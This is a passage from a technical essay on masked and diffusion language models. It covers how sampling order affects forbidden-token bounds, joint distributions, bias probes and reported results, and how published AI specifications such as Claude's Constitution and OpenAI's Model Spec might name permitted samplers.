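Some requirements don't depend much on the sampler. Suppose a developer wants certain tokens never to appear, and in every context the network gives all the forbidden tokens together a probability of at most ε. Then any procedure that makes N draws satisfies

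P(at least one forbidden token) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^N ≤ Nε

The next draw avoids the forbidden tokens with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever has happened so far. All N draws therefore avoid them with probability at least (1 − ε)^N. The argument doesn't depend on which gap the program fills or why. It covers confidence-based rules, parallel filling, revision and resampling, and it doesn't require the conditionals to be compatible.

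If ε is one in a million, a program that draws 256 tokens has at most a 0.026% chance of producing a forbidden one. For 10,000 steps of resampling, the limit is 1%. Discarded draws count too, because a program could examine several drawn tokens and keep the forbidden one. If a program draws a token for every remaining gap but keeps only one per pass, a 256-token text takes 32,896 draws, so the limit is 3.3%.

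ε must apply to the probabilities after any change of temperature or cut-off. Suppose a forbidden token has a probability of 1% and 990 allowed tokens have 0.1% each. A program that always picks the most likely token will pick the forbidden one every time. Milder cut-offs increase the forbidden share less. For example, if a program keeps only the most likely tokens that together have at least 90% of the probability, that share can grow by a factor of at most 1/0.9.

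Testing can't establish ε for every context because there are too many contexts to test. But a developer can enforce the requirement by setting the probability of forbidden tokens to zero before each draw. This makes ε zero for every sampler that includes this step.

This protection doesn't cover requirements on combinations of tokens. In the running example, A and B are each "yes" half the time under every sampler in the table, but they agree between 50% and 90% of the time, depending on the sampler. Parallel filling can produce combinations that the full conditionals almost rule out, such as "New Aires".

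Filling one token at a time makes short combinations easier to bound. The program can produce "New Aires" only by drawing "Aires" after "New" is in place, or "New" after "Aires" is, so the bound applies if both probabilities are small. A tester has to check both, because one can be much larger than the other. In the example, the chance of completing a mismatch is 0.1 when A is filled last and 0.4 when B is.

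This approach fails for long combinations, such as a set of dangerous instructions. Once every other word is visible, a good network will give the last one a probability close to one, so the bound is useless. Any protection has to come from the program's earlier choices, and the contexts for those choices depend on the order in which it makes them.

Truth is also a property of whole sentences. One of Sana and colleagues' BERT chains was stuck for about 8,000 steps on a sentence claiming that people in 20th-century England served ornamental guacamole with "boiled cigars". The researchers attribute such traps to how words occur together in the training data, which can make each word likely given the others even when the sentence is false.

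### Whether a masked model has a joint distribution

Researchers appear to disagree about whether a masked model has a joint distribution. Sana and colleagues conclude that the conditionals of masked models are "fundamentally incompatible with any joint distribution". Taguchi objects to the inference that such a model has no joint distribution, because it has one for every order in which its gaps can be filled. Turok and colleagues go further and count one for every unmasking rule.

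Taguchi checked this on sequences of six symbols, using conditionals designed to fit no joint distribution. For a fixed order, the probabilities of all 4,096 sequences still added up to one within rounding error.

Both positions are correct because they concern different distributions. Sana and colleagues mean a distribution that has all the network's full conditionals, and none exists. Both Taguchi and Turok and colleagues mean a distribution over finished texts, and there are many. The network alone therefore has no rate of agreement for a specification to refer to, but each sampler has a definite rate that a tester can measure.

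They differ over what to study instead. Sana and colleagues use resampling to explore the network's overall structure, while Turok and colleagues score the sampler that people run. One of Taguchi's measures compares the probability of a text with that of the same text reversed. Taguchi declines to choose an order for masked models, and so reports this measure only for autoregressive models.

The type of network explains some of the difference. Sana and colleagues tested BERT and related models, which learned to predict hidden tokens with most of the text visible, so resampling one token at a time suits them. LLaDA learned to predict with any fraction of the text hidden, and it generates text by filling in the gaps.

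### Random order as the default

One could also settle the question by treating random-order generation as the model's true distribution. Turok and colleagues don't argue for this, but parts of their account could support it. The usual training objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of the data under random order. In its original mathematical definition, a masked diffusion model also reveals positions at random. Random order treats all positions alike, so it needs no arbitrary choice between left-to-right and right-to-left. Under random order, the rate of agreement in the running example would be 75%, and the network would fail.

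The argument from training only weakly supports random order. Training reduces the errors of individual predictions, and other orders use the same predictions. If training were perfect, every one-at-a-time order would match the data equally well, so the objective gives no reason to prefer random order as a description of the trained model. Later training can also have a different target. TraceRL, for example, trains a model on the paths of its own sampler, so by the same argument the model's true distribution would change with each stage of training. The argument doesn't apply to BERT, because BERT's training doesn't match random-order generation.

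Random order also tends to understate how well these models can perform. Turok and colleagues converted LLaDA's scores for multiple-choice answers into probabilities and corrected them for general overconfidence. They measured the remaining error with the Brier score, which penalises confident wrong answers (lower is better). The average was 0.627 with the ELBO, 0.608 with the most confident position first and 0.594 from left to right. The ELBO is only a bound, which may explain part of the difference, but large models rarely generate in random order anyway. Random order is a reasonable reference for comparing networks when nobody has specified a sampler, but a poor basis for claims about what users will get.

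### Temperature and prompts

One objection is that autoregressive models have the same problem, because their output also changes with the temperature and the prompt. Suppose that at temperature 1 an autoregressive model makes A "yes" half the time and makes B match A with probability 0.6. At a temperature of 0.5, the tokens agree 69% of the time, and below about 0.29 they agree more than 80% of the time. The same network can therefore pass or fail the specification depending on the temperature.

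An autoregressive model has a default joint distribution, defined by its unaltered conditionals. Changing the temperature alters these conditionals by a known formula, and the new ones also define a single joint distribution. A prompt at the start of the text conditions the default distribution without replacing it. In the masked network, by contrast, changing only the prediction order raises agreement from 60% to 90% without altering any conditional. No formula connects the two figures, because they depend on different predictions.

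A default distribution is less useful for describing a product, however, because users may never see it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company lowered two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026, accidentally lowered a third, and restored the third on February 4. On January 22, it also updated GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the model more conversational. The notes mention no change to the networks in either case. A specification for a deployed product therefore has to cover settings and system prompts, even if the network is autoregressive.

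The default distribution is more useful in research and training, where it gives everyone the same reference for scoring texts, comparing models and measuring how far training has moved a model. A masked model has no such reference until someone specifies an order, so the two kinds of model still differ, even though the objection is right about products.

### Bias probes and reported results

Many tests of masked models hide one word and examine the network's predictions. To test for gender bias, a researcher might hide the pronoun in a sentence about a nurse. Sana and colleagues explain that if the model's conditionals were compatible, the ratio of the probabilities of "she" and "he" in this test would equal the ratio of the two complete sentences' frequencies under resampling. When the conditionals are incompatible, the test and the generated text can show different biases.

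Suppose A is "she" or "he", B is "nurse" or "engineer", and the numbers are those of the running example, with "she" and "nurse" counting as a match. If the pronoun next to "nurse" is hidden, the model gives "she" a probability of 90%. It gives "nurse" a probability of 60% when the occupation next to "she" is hidden, so two probes of the same association disagree. When a program uses the model to write both words, the share of its "nurse" outputs that contain "she" is 60% if it writes the pronoun first, 75% if it chooses the order at random, and 50% if it fills both gaps at once.

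Researchers also score whole sentences by pseudo-likelihood, the product of the full conditionals. In the example, this gives "she nurse" 13.5 times the score of "he nurse", while the true ratio is 1.5 if the pronoun comes first and 9 if the occupation does. Sana and colleagues say it is unjustified to use these scores as if the conditionals defined a joint distribution. They did not measure how much the scores differ from the frequencies that resampling produces, so the size of the error in real networks is unclear.

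Single-gap tests remain valid for products that fill single gaps, such as a tool that suggests a replacement word, but they can't substitute for tests of generated text. Resampling can reveal patterns that single-gap tests miss. In Sana and colleagues' long runs, RoBERTa tended to settle into news-like or multilingual political fragments, while ModernBERT more often moved towards instructions or code. But these patterns may not appear in text from a diffusion model that fills each gap once.

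A report should therefore describe the sampler behind each result in enough detail for someone else to run it, including the unmasking rule and how it breaks ties, the number of tokens per step, the block size, the temperature and any cut-offs, the answer length, and whether the sampler revises finished tokens. If a test scores fixed answers, the report should also give the scoring order, since the scoring method can change accuracy, as it did for LLaDA-8B.

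### Published specifications

AI companies describe what their specifications cover in everyday terms. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for "Claude's values and behavior" and covers the general-access models that Anthropic offers in its products and through its API. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Model Spec "our formal framework for model behavior" and says it covers how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely. Neither description of scope names a decoding procedure.

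The constitution's focus on deployed models fits the idea of a named sampler, because every deployed model has one. But Askell and colleagues also want Claude to be able to act in ways that are "safe and beneficial across all circumstances", which is closer to a worst-case requirement. They generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, and accept that this makes behaviour harder to predict and evaluate. Much of the document therefore can't be reduced to a rate, such as 80% agreement, under any sampler.

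Both documents contain firmer rules. The constitution lists a few things Claude should never do. OpenAI separates hard rules, which users and developers can't override, from defaults they can change. For a diffusion model, it would make sense to require hard rules to hold under every sampler the company offers, and defaults only under the standard one.

OpenAI already revises its document as its models change. According to the release notes, the August 2026 update removed guidance written for pre-reasoning models. A company that applied a similar document to a diffusion model could likewise revise it to list the permitted samplers.
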